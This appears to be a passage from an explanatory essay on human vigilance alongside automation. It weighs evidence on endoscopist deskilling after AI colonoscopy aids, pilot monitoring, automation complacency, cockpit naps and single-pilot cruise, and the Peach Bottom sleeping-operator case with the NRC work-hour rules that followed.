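Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre,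 when doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI.

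Other research makes that plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI helped them, and another in which doctors found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may search less of the bowel wall themselves.

But the Polish comparison had no control group of centres without AI, and the patients were different before and after. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as careful as before. The researchers could not fully adjust for this because the reason for the examination is missing from the records in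 more than a third of cases.

The procedures done with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though that difference was not statistically significant. In 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. With a similar gain in Poland and no change in patients, the assisted rate should have risen well above 28.4%. The software may have improved detection little there, or the doctors may have become less careful even when using it, but a change in patients explains both falls more simply.

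Most of the fall also came from a few doctors. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so any loss was mainly in detecting less dangerous growths.

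Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But that experience is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost a skill, since they had practised for 27.6 years on average and still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how hard they looked than what they could see. Replying to letters about the study, the researchers call it hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

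If it is, hospitals should also read other trials of AI differently. In the Polish figures, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates are lower than before AI was introduced. A randomised trial that compares assisted and unassisted procedures by the same doctors could therefore exaggerate the benefit, because using AI might have lowered the doctors' unassisted detection rate.

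### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists as they worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma), so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

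| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The apparent lasting gain among inexperienced doctors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of their group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

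These results weaken the case for lasting skill loss but don't refute the Polish finding. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of care might appear during use and fade afterwards. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so both results could be right if using AI makes doctors worse mainly at finding tiny growths. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegians is also wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points.

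Japanese endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without AI over three years, and their unassisted detection did not decline. However, they could have improved for other reasons in that time, hiding a loss of skill. In the same study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The difference was too large to be chance, but the study was observational and doctors rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so a difference between the patients seems more likely.

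### Scheduled practice without AI

Several doctors responded to the Polish study by proposing regular work without AI, much as some airlines have pilots fly by hand. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who hand a task to a reliable tool will naturally practise it less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmless as long as somebody can still cope when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, propose unassisted sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search systematically.

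Neither proposal includes a trial of such practice. The Polish and Norwegian researchers did not test it either, because they did not compare doctors who had scheduled unassisted sessions with doctors who always used AI. The Polish results are still discouraging, because those doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than a practice schedule would probably require, and their unassisted detection still fell. Either AI did not cause the decline, or simply switching it off now and then is not enough to prevent it.

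Practice might work better with feedback. A hospital could record an unassisted colonoscopy, run the software on the video afterwards and show the doctor what she missed. To test this, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to constant AI assistance, unassisted sessions or unassisted sessions with feedback, then compare how the three groups perform with the software off.

Unassisted sessions may also harm patients. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, a hospital that switches it off for one colonoscopy in ten will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. The harm could be close to zero with experienced doctors, who gained nothing measurable from AI in Norway. Simulation avoids this problem, but doctors may search a simulated bowel more carefully than a real one at the end of a long list.

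Separate audits are easier to start, but they need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need to compare about 800 unassisted colonoscopies from before the change with 800 from after it. A group of centres could do this in a few months, but a single endoscopist could lose a fifth of her detection rate long before she had done enough unassisted colonoscopies to detect the fall.

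## Airline pilots: training to monitor, hand-flying and planned naps

An autopilot can fly most of a long flight, so the crew may spend hours watching it, often at night and several time zones from home. Aviation regulators already recommend that pilots regularly practice flying by hand, much as some doctors want regular practice without AI. Airlines also teach pilots how to monitor the automation, and some let them take planned naps in their seats.

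### How two pilots divide the work

On a modern airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by giving instructions to the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio and checklists, and also checks what the aircraft and the other pilot are doing. Airlines used to call this pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA promoted the term "pilot monitoring" instead, reasoning that it made more sense to name pilots after what they do.

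How the two pilots divide tasks depends on whether the autopilot is on. When it is on, the pilot flying typically selects a new heading and the pilot monitoring checks it. When it is off, the pilot flying is busy flying by hand, so she asks the pilot monitoring to select the heading and then turns the aircraft herself. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* sets out this division of tasks. The FAA covers monitoring duties together with standard procedures in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), so that monitoring is an assigned job rather than something a pilot does only when she is free.

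Monitoring training teaches pilots to scan their instruments in a set pattern, so that they check each one regularly. They also learn to make callouts, which are standard phrases spoken at fixed points, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Callouts give the monitoring pilot something to do, and if she misses one, her colleague learns that her attention has slipped. Pilots also learn to cross-check, so when one enters an altitude, the other compares it with the controller's instruction.

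Nobody can monitor at full intensity for ten hours, so pilots also learn when monitoring matters most. An aircraft that is climbing, descending or turning can leave its intended path quickly, whereas in level cruise the crew has more time to notice a deviation. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide grades situations by how vulnerable the flight path is and recommends how pilots should monitor in each. In practice, a pilot should do paperwork in the cruise rather than during a descent.

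The case for this training comes largely from accidents. The FAA has published a recommendation that lists many accidents and incidents to which poor monitoring contributed, including the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. It attributes these failures to airlines' monitoring procedures and poor training as well as to the crews. These accidents are good evidence that monitoring fails, but they can't show that trained crews would have done better. To find out, an airline could randomly assign some crews to extra monitoring training, then put small errors, such as a wrong altitude in the autopilot, into every crew's next simulator session and count how many each group caught.

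Training also has to account for mind wandering. The psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had airline pilots do routine monitoring in a simulator. Unlike the people who watched Mackworth's clock, the pilots did not get worse over time. They missed things when another task interrupted them. Without interruptions, their minds wandered a good deal, mostly when a lapse would not show in their performance. If no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Requiring pilots to monitor continuously is therefore probably unrealistic, and a procedure that sets times when they can safely relax may work better.

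### Experiments on automation complacency

Pilots who stay alert may still stop checking a system that usually works. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, who learned a simple flight simulation for the experiment. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer left its normal position. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

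The software's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between two levels every ten minutes for the other. Towards the end, the researchers switched the software off for both groups.

| | Share of faults the software caught | Faults left for the person in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |
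| Everyone, last 20 minutes | 0% | 16 |

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, comparing those whose software had constant reliability with those whose software varied in reliability. In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's missed faults they caught. After that, the varying-reliability group caught significantly more, and the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. This group's detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the software was turned off, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

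Parasuraman's group had expected this because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way. A system whose performance changes keeps people from settling on a fixed view.

More surprisingly, people did no better with constant low reliability than with constant high reliability, although they had seven faults to find every ten minutes instead of two. Given the prevalence effect, the more frequent faults should have been easier to find. But each of these subgroups was so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

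The ten-second limit matters when applying these results to a cockpit. Suppose that a person looks at the gauges every T seconds, recognises any fault she sees, and has d seconds before it disappears. If T is longer than d, then:

share of faults caught = d / T

If each fault stays on the display for ten seconds, someone who looks every 12.5 seconds catches 80% of them, and someone who looks every 30 seconds catches a third. If each fault stayed for a minute, both would catch them all. Complacency on this scale would therefore do the most harm when a fault soon becomes dangerous, as it can shortly before landing. During cruise, it might only mean that the fault is found later.

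The researchers also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but said that the software was not fully reliable and that people had to catch what it missed. Participants may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. In the 1993 experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments was a way of dividing attention among several tasks, so it should be most common when pilots are busy, unlike passive fatigue.

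An airline would not make an autopilot less reliable to keep pilots interested, and simple arithmetic shows why. If the machine handles a share R of faults and the person catches a share h of the rest, then:

share of faults missed by both = (1 − R)(1 − h)

Suppose, for illustration, that people catch 30% of what a steady machine misses and 80% of what a varying machine misses. They then miss 70% of the steady machine's failures and 20% of the varying machine's, so the varying machine is better overall only if it fails less than 3.5 times as often. The software in the 1992 experiment met that condition, since it missed 28% of faults on average when it varied and 12.5% when its reliability was constantly high. Person and software together did perform better with varying reliability. In an aircraft, however, each additional failure is a hazard, and the crew may be too busy to deal with it.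 Two safer ways to keep people checking are to have them do the task themselves for a while and to let them experience failures in training.

### A short return to manual control

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested briefly returning an automated task to the people supervising it. Participants again tracked a target and managed fuel while software monitored the engines, this time in three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the comparison groups, the software kept the task throughout.

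All the groups detected few of the software's failures in their first 40 minutes with it. Two groups then took manual control for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures afterwards. The improvement was measured for at most 40 minutes, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last through a long flight.

It is also unclear why the ten minutes helped. Doing the engine task by hand may have reminded people what a fault looks like. It may also have led them to expect faults more often, because they saw every fault, not just the few that the software misses. Or they may have taken being given the task as a sign that it mattered. An airline would need to know which explanation was right to get the benefit at the lowest cost. If the benefit came from changed expectations, a few simulated faults before a flight might help as much as manual control.

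The version for poor monitors is harder to use in an aircraft because the researchers identified poor monitors by creating failures, which an airline can't do in normal flight. A fixed schedule is cruder, but it doesn't require measuring how well each pilot monitors, and it resembles the short period of manual control that Bainbridge wanted in every shift.

### Letting trainees experience failures

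In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared two ways of teaching trainees that automation can fail. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with help from a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the system missing faults, while others only heard that it might fail.

Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, in which people fail to act because the automation did not prompt them. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and were just as likely to make commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice.

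So participants learned about the failure they had seen but did not apply the lesson to a different one. If pilots respond the same way, an airline that uses the simulator to demonstrate an alarm that fails to sound should also demonstrate a false alarm, a wrong diagnosis and an autopilot in the wrong mode. The list of failures to demonstrate grows quickly and, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

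The timing of a failure may matter too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures had stronger effects than good experiences. A single demonstration of a failure in training might therefore outweigh many uneventful hours. But it might also lead trainees to distrust a system that is usually right, and so waste time checking it or ignore a correct warning.

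These experiments, like Parasuraman's, used simulations that participants could learn quickly. Airline pilots know their systems far better and have much more to lose from missing a fault, but they have also watched those systems work for thousands of hours. Their experience could therefore make them more or less complacent.

### Flying by hand

The FAA's current guidance on hand-flying, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage it. It advises that pilots at least periodically fly an entire departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. It also suggests practising with different parts of the automation switched off. A pilot might turn off the autopilot but keep the autothrottle, which controls engine power, and the flight director, which shows her where to steer. On another flight she might turn off all three. These are recommendations, so an airline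 can choose a more restrictive policy.

Hand-flying mainly counters the loss of skill, though the 1996 experiment suggests that it might also improve monitoring afterwards. The first of the two studies that Parasuraman's group published in 1992 tested for a loss of skill. Another 24 young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one of them automated for ten minutes. When they resumed doing that task by hand, they performed about as well as before. Ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade, so the result is little guide to how pilots perform after years of using the autopilot. It does suggest that brief switches between manual and automatic control are not harmful in themselves. The same participants noticed only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the researchers had introduced into the automated tasks, depending on the task.

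Long-haul pilots get few chances to practise hand-flying. A pilot who makes four long flights a month and is the pilot flying on half of them flies two departures and two arrivals. If she does ten minutes of each by hand, she gets 40 minutes of practice a month. A short-haul pilot could get as much in a couple of days.

Hand-flying practice on real flights also has drawbacks. The pilot flying has less attention left for planning, and the other pilot has more to watch and more buttons to press. Departures and arrivals are also when the flight path most needs monitoring. Crews can reduce the risk by choosing good weather and quiet airspace. They then get no practice in the conditions where a failure would be hardest to handle, but simulators can provide it.

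### NASA's cockpit nap study

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, NASA tested whether a planned nap in the cockpit would help pilots who had lost sleep, in a study co-sponsored by the FAA. Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994) reported the results in *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*. The 21 volunteers were airline pilots flying Boeing 747s, which then had a crew of three. Each was on a 12-day pattern of flights across the Pacific, and the researchers studied four consecutive flights in the middle of it, two by day and two by night.

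The researchers randomly assigned 12 pilots to a nap group and nine to a comparison group. Each pilot in the nap group had 40 minutes to rest in their seat during the cruise, while the other two crew members flew. They rested one at a time, in an order agreed beforehand, and the pilot who would land had first choice. A researcher woke the pilot, who then had 20 minutes to recover and hear what had happened before resuming work. All rests ended at least an hour before descent. The comparison group continued their usual work during a matching 40 minutes.

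Pilots slept on 93% of their opportunities to nap, for 26 minutes on average. They took less than six minutes to fall asleep, close to the level sleep specialists regard as a sign of excessive sleepiness. Four of the nine pilots in the comparison group also fell asleep during their 40 minutes, despite instructions to keep working, and at least one slept for over ten minutes.

The researchers counted lapses (responses slower than half a second) on the psychomotor vigilance task. They also recorded brain waves and eye movements during roughly the last 90 minutes of each flight and counted "microevents", signs of drowsiness lasting more than five seconds.

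| | Nap group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 12 | 9 |
| Lapses in flight | 81 | 124 |
| Lapses per pilot | 6.8 | 13.8 |
| Pilots with at least one microevent | 50% | 78% |
| Average number of microevents | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Microevents in the last 30 minutes of flight | 0 | 22 |

Pilots who could nap had about half as many lapses per person as those who could not. The totals may understate the benefit because they include a test taken before the rest period. However, a few very sleepy people can account for many of the lapses in a group of nine. Pilots also knew which group they were in, but Rosekind and colleagues doubt that the comparison group simply tried less hard. They note that the groups performed alike before each flight and that the brain-wave recordings of drowsiness, which are hard to fake, agreed with the reaction times.

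The nap did not make up for the pilots' lack of sleep. By the ninth day, 18 of the 21 had lost at least four hours of their usual sleep, and the average loss was about nine hours. Pilots who napped did not rate themselves as more alert, although tests showed that they were. This matters for airlines that rely on tired pilots to report how tired they are.

The study is often quoted as showing that a 26-minute nap improves performance by 34% and alertness by 54%. According to JDA Solutions' *FAA’s different policy on Planned Cockpit Rest*, people usually take these figures from a 1995 summary paper. The counts of lapses and microevents in the 1994 report are easier to interpret because it is clear what the researchers counted.

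Rosekind and colleagues did not measure sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel on waking. They thought it was probably not a problem, because deep sleep made up only 8% of the naps, pilots had 20 minutes to recover, and nobody reported difficulty. They also warned that their results did not cover two-person crews. In their study, two crew members stayed awake while the third slept, and two NASA researchers were also on the flight deck.

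### Rules on controlled rest

Most airliners now have two pilots on the flight deck, so when one naps, the other must fly, monitor the automation and stay awake alone. Several regulators still allow these naps, which are called controlled rest. *Flight Crew In-Seat Rest*, an article on the practice, gives these recommended times.

| | Rest | Recovery before resuming work |
|---|---|---|
| NASA study | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
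| India's aviation regulator | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| British Airways and Cathay Pacific | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

The FAA did not follow, although it had helped pay for the research and Rosekind and colleagues had recommended planned naps for three-person crews. It has been more willing to accept naps by air traffic controllers, who can leave the operations room to sleep. Its caution about pilots is understandable because NASA did not test two-person crews. But the comparison group showed that banning naps does not keep pilots awake, and when a nap is planned, the other pilot at least knows that their colleague is asleep.

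Unlike NASA's planned naps, controlled rest is meant for pilots who unexpectedly feel tired. Hilditch and colleagues (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline for about two weeks and found that they took controlled rest on 110 of 239 flights (46%). Fatigue that occurs this often is predictable. The pilots may have been using naps to make up for rosters that left them short of sleep, in which case the rosters need attention too.

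Pilots can sleep better if the airline adds extra crew, so some can leave the flight deck and lie down. A review published by the CAA found that sleep in an aircraft bunk can be as restorative as sleep in a bed if the bunk is quiet and dark enough. Sleep in a seat is probably worse, partly because of the angle of the backrest. Longer and deeper sleep can leave pilots groggier when they wake, so they need more time before they take over.

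Napping rules for two-pilot crews need evidence about the pilot who stays awake as much as the one who naps, because a rested pilot is little use if her colleague dozed off while she slept. In *Pros and cons of strategic napping on long haul flights*, Valk and Simons (1998) assessed the alertness of both pilots during a 40-minute rest period.

### How a fatigue risk management system works

Naps deal with sleepiness that has already developed. Airlines try to prevent sleepiness by limiting working hours. Some also use a fatigue risk management system, which predicts where fatigue will be worst and then checks the prediction.

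The airline first runs its planned roster through a model of alertness. Such models usually combine the time a person has been awake with the body's daily rhythm. A crude version, with invented numbers, is:

alertness = 100 − 2 × (hours awake) + 15 × cos[2π(t − 17) / 24]

Here, t is the time of day on the pilot's body clock. The last term adds 15 points at 5 p.m. and subtracts 15 at 5 a.m. Two duties can both comply with a ten-hour limit and still leave one pilot much sleepier than the other at landing. A pilot who gets up at 6 a.m. and works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. finishes with a score of about 90, while one who gets up at 10 a.m. and works from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. finishes with about 45.

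The model assumes that she didn't sleep before work, but many pilots nap before a night flight, so the airline collects data on the routes that look worst. Pilots wear a wrist monitor that estimates sleep from movement, keep a sleep diary and take a short reaction-time test, ideally just before descent. They can also report fatigue at any time, but the airline has to protect them from punishment to get honest reports. These reports can't replace the tests, because NASA's pilots could not feel the benefit of a nap that showed up in their reaction times.

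If the data confirm a problem, the airline makes a change, such as moving the departure, lengthening the stopover, adding a third pilot or planning a nap. Then it measures again, because a change can fail or move the problem elsewhere. A longer stopover doesn't help much if it ends just as the pilot's body clock is ready for sleep. Managers, pilots and the regulator review the results regularly, and the airline repeats the process when the timetable changes.

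The sleep records from the NASA study show that pilots can build up a sleep debt even when their schedules meet fixed limits on rest. The pilots typically worked for 12 hours and then had 24 hours off, which would satisfy most minimum-rest rules. They slept for 28% of each 36-hour cycle, compared with about 33% of their time at home, a loss of 1.8 hours per cycle. Over nine days, or six cycles, that would add up to almost 11 hours of lost sleep. The measured average was about nine hours.

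An inspector can check a roster against fixed limits in minutes, and a pilot can refuse a duty that exceeds them without proving that she is tired. With a fatigue risk management system, the airline collects and interprets the data and pays for any change, so it has a financial reason to find its rosters safe. A small airline may also have too few pilots on a route to collect reliable data. Regulators usually keep fixed limits as the default and let an airline depart from them only if it can show that its system controls the risk. That seems the right arrangement, since the limits still protect pilots if the airline's analysis is wrong.

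### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed going further than controlled rest. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other slept. Airlines could then make some long flights with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a three-year research project on this idea and on flights with only one pilot on board. EASA says single-pilot cruise would have to be at least as safe overall as today's two-pilot operations.

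That is a demanding test. Suppose the second pilot now catches 70% of the faults and errors that the first one misses. A pilot flying alone would then let more than three times as many through, unless new technology caught the same 70%. The technology would also have to detect if the pilot fell asleep or became ill, and wake the other pilot in time.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, as quoted in African Pilot's *single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. This does not prove that current technology cannot match two pilots, as African Pilot suggests, because a lack of proof that two arrangements are equally safe is not proof that one is more dangerous. But the burden of proof rests on those who want to remove a pilot, so the practical result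 is the same for now. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the regulator's decision effectively halts regulatory progress on the proposals.

According to AFM, the project found that today's cockpit technology could not adequately reduce the risks from fatigue, drowsiness, a pilot's incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking. Several of these risks make each other worse. A pilot alone at night has nobody to talk to, so she is more likely to become bored and drowsy, and nobody is there to notice her drowsiness or a missed callout. Most of the habits that monitoring training teaches depend on a colleague listening.

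Existing flights offer limited guidance on single-pilot cruise. Controlled rest leaves one pilot of a two-person crew awake, but only for about 45 minutes, with a lightly sleeping colleague in the next seat. Single-pilot cruise would last much longer, and the colleague might be deeply asleep elsewhere. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, argue that data from long-haul flights with extra pilots cannot be used to predict how boredom or grogginess would affect these crews. On those flights, the pilots on duty have company, and a pilot who has just woken up does not have to take over alone. EASA's project addressed both boredom and grogginess in its *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*.

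Simons and colleagues also object that a pilot alone in the cockpit will sometimes need the toilet and have to wake her colleague to take over. The colleague then loses sleep and may be groggy while alone at the controls.

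## Nuclear control rooms: legal limits on working hours

Operators in a nuclear control room always have colleagues on duty, but at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, most of a crew sometimes fell asleep at the same time. Federal law now limits how long American control-room operators may work, and its rules on rest are stricter than those for air traffic controllers.

### A crew's work in normal running

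A typical crew has two or more licensed operators at the control panels and a senior operator who supervises them. Other operators walk round the plant, reading local gauges and looking for leaks. A reactor can run steadily at full power for months while the crew compares readings, writes log entries, tests standby equipment and approves maintenance. Most alarms concern something minor. Nights are quieter because most maintenance and testing happens during the day. In an emergency, automatic systems shut the reactor down within seconds, and the crew then follows written procedures to keep the fuel cool.

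### Peach Bottom

In June 1985 an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, visited the Peach Bottom plant during a night shift. According to a later NRC account, he saw an operator at the Unit 3 panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The NRC confirmed nearly two years later that this was common. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling.

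The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties over at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Operators had also sometimes left the control-room area unattended, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, and that on another several were playing video games around a computer.

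The NRC blamed managers as well as operators. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives plant and corporate management's failure to identify and correct the problem as one of the reasons for the shutdown. Zack Pate, president of the industry's safety institute, called it "a major breakdown in the management of a nuclear facility" (quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*). Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, replied that it had been working on the plant's problems since 1984 but had not corrected their root causes. Its senior managers accepted responsibility.

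The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The NRC had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown cost far more, about $250 million in total, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant.

Before the NRC allowed a restart in 1989, the company promised remedies ranging from a new shift rotation to less comfortable chairs, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. Less comfortable chairs may make it harder to doze, but they don't relieve tiredness or boredom. The video games suggest that boredom was part of the problem, since people desperate for sleep don't usually gather round a computer. The worst shift lasted only eight hours, so a limit on shift length would not have prevented what happened.

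### From guidelines to enforceable limits

Since 1982, NRC guidelines had advised plants to keep operators to 16 hours of work in any 24, 24 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days. Managers could authorise exceptions, and the guidelines left important terms vague, so inspectors had trouble showing that a plant had broken them. In 2005 the NRC proposed requirements that it described as "clear and enforceable" in its summary of public comments. It adopted a rule in 2008, and plants began to apply it in 2009. The rule raised the limit for any 48 hours slightly, from 24 to 26, but its larger changes were to make the limits law and to give operators a right to regular days off.

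The NRC restricted the rule to people whose mistakes could cause harm quickly, such as operators, maintenance workers and guards, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. A tired engineer can also make a mistake, but a second engineer must check the work and a third person must approve it. Danielle Brian, who ran a watchdog group, supported the rule in 2007 but warned that it might not go far enough (Brian, in *POGO Letter to NRC Chairman Dale Klein*).

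### Checking a roster against the rule

Subpart I of Part 26 of the federal nuclear regulations sets the current limits, and eCFR's *Work hours* gives their text as of July 2026. On a common four-week roster, an operator works day shifts from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and night shifts from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Four night shifts |
| 5–7 | Off |
| 8–10 | Three day shifts |
| 11 | Off |
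| 12–14 | Three night shifts |
| 15–17 | Off |
| 18–21 | Four day shifts |
| 22–28 | Off |

The roster complies with every limit:

| Requirement | On this roster |
|---|---|
| No more than 16 hours' work in any 24 | 12 |
| No more than 26 hours in any 48 | 24 |
| No more than 72 hours in any seven days | 72 at most |
| At least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 if a crew is changing schedule | 12 |
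| At least one break of 34 hours in any nine days | Every run of shifts ends with at least 48 hours off |
| Either an average of at least 2.5 days off a week | 3.5 |
| Or an average of no more than 54 hours' work a week | 42 |

The seven-day limit of 72 hours is the tightest. The operator works exactly 72 hours from 7 a.m. on day 8 to 7 a.m. on day 15, so one hour of overtime would put her over the limit. Shift handovers don't count toward it, so she can stay to brief the next crew.

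This legal roster is still tiring. She works three day shifts and starts nights 48 hours later, before her body clock can adjust. A "day off" is any calendar day on which she doesn't start a shift, so day 5 counts even though she works until 7 a.m. that day. The rule also requires, in general terms, that work be scheduled so that the length, frequency and order of shifts don't impair people. An inspector could use this requirement against a bad sequence of shifts, but would find it harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

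The 10-hour minimum break between shifts would rule out the old version of air traffic controllers' "rattler" roster, unless the plant could justify the roster's short breaks as part of a crew's change of schedule.

### What the industry objected to

The option of a 54-hour average came from the industry. In 2010 its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to replace the minimum days off with an average of no more than 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter. The institute accepted the limits for 24 hours, 48 hours and seven days, but called the days-off requirement too complex and inflexible. It claimed that unintended consequences had "diminished the safety benefits of the rule", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2011).

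In 2011 the NRC agreed to an average of 54 hours a week, calculated over no more than six weeks. If the average were calculated over a 13-week quarter, an operator could work 72 hours a week for six weeks and about 39 hours a week for the other seven. Over six weeks, an operator who worked 72 hours a week for three weeks would have to average 36 for the other three.

For operators on 12-hour shifts, both options allow 54 hours of work a week, because two and a half days off leave 4.5 shifts. Under the days-off option, guards on 12-hour shifts must have three days off a week, which leaves 48 hours. The option that limits average hours therefore lets plants schedule guards for six more hours a week.

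The limits on weekly hours also affect costs, because a plant has to employ spare operators. Four people working 42 hours each can staff one post all week, before any allowance for leave and training. If one resigns, the other three would need to work 56 hours each, over the limit. The plant can therefore cover a vacancy with overtime for a few weeks but not indefinitely. It must also review its hours and waivers every year to judge whether it has enough staff. Air traffic controllers have no comparable protection against long-term understaffing.

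Plants need far more labour during an outage, when they shut a reactor for refuelling and repairs. For the first 60 days, operators working on the outage are exempt from the usual days off and weekly average, though they must have three days off in every 15. That allows twelve 12-hour shifts in 15 days, or about 67 hours a week. Operators therefore work their longest hours when the plant is in an unusual state and many jobs are under way. Some danger remains after fission stops, because the fuel still needs cooling.

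### Waivers and declarations of fatigue

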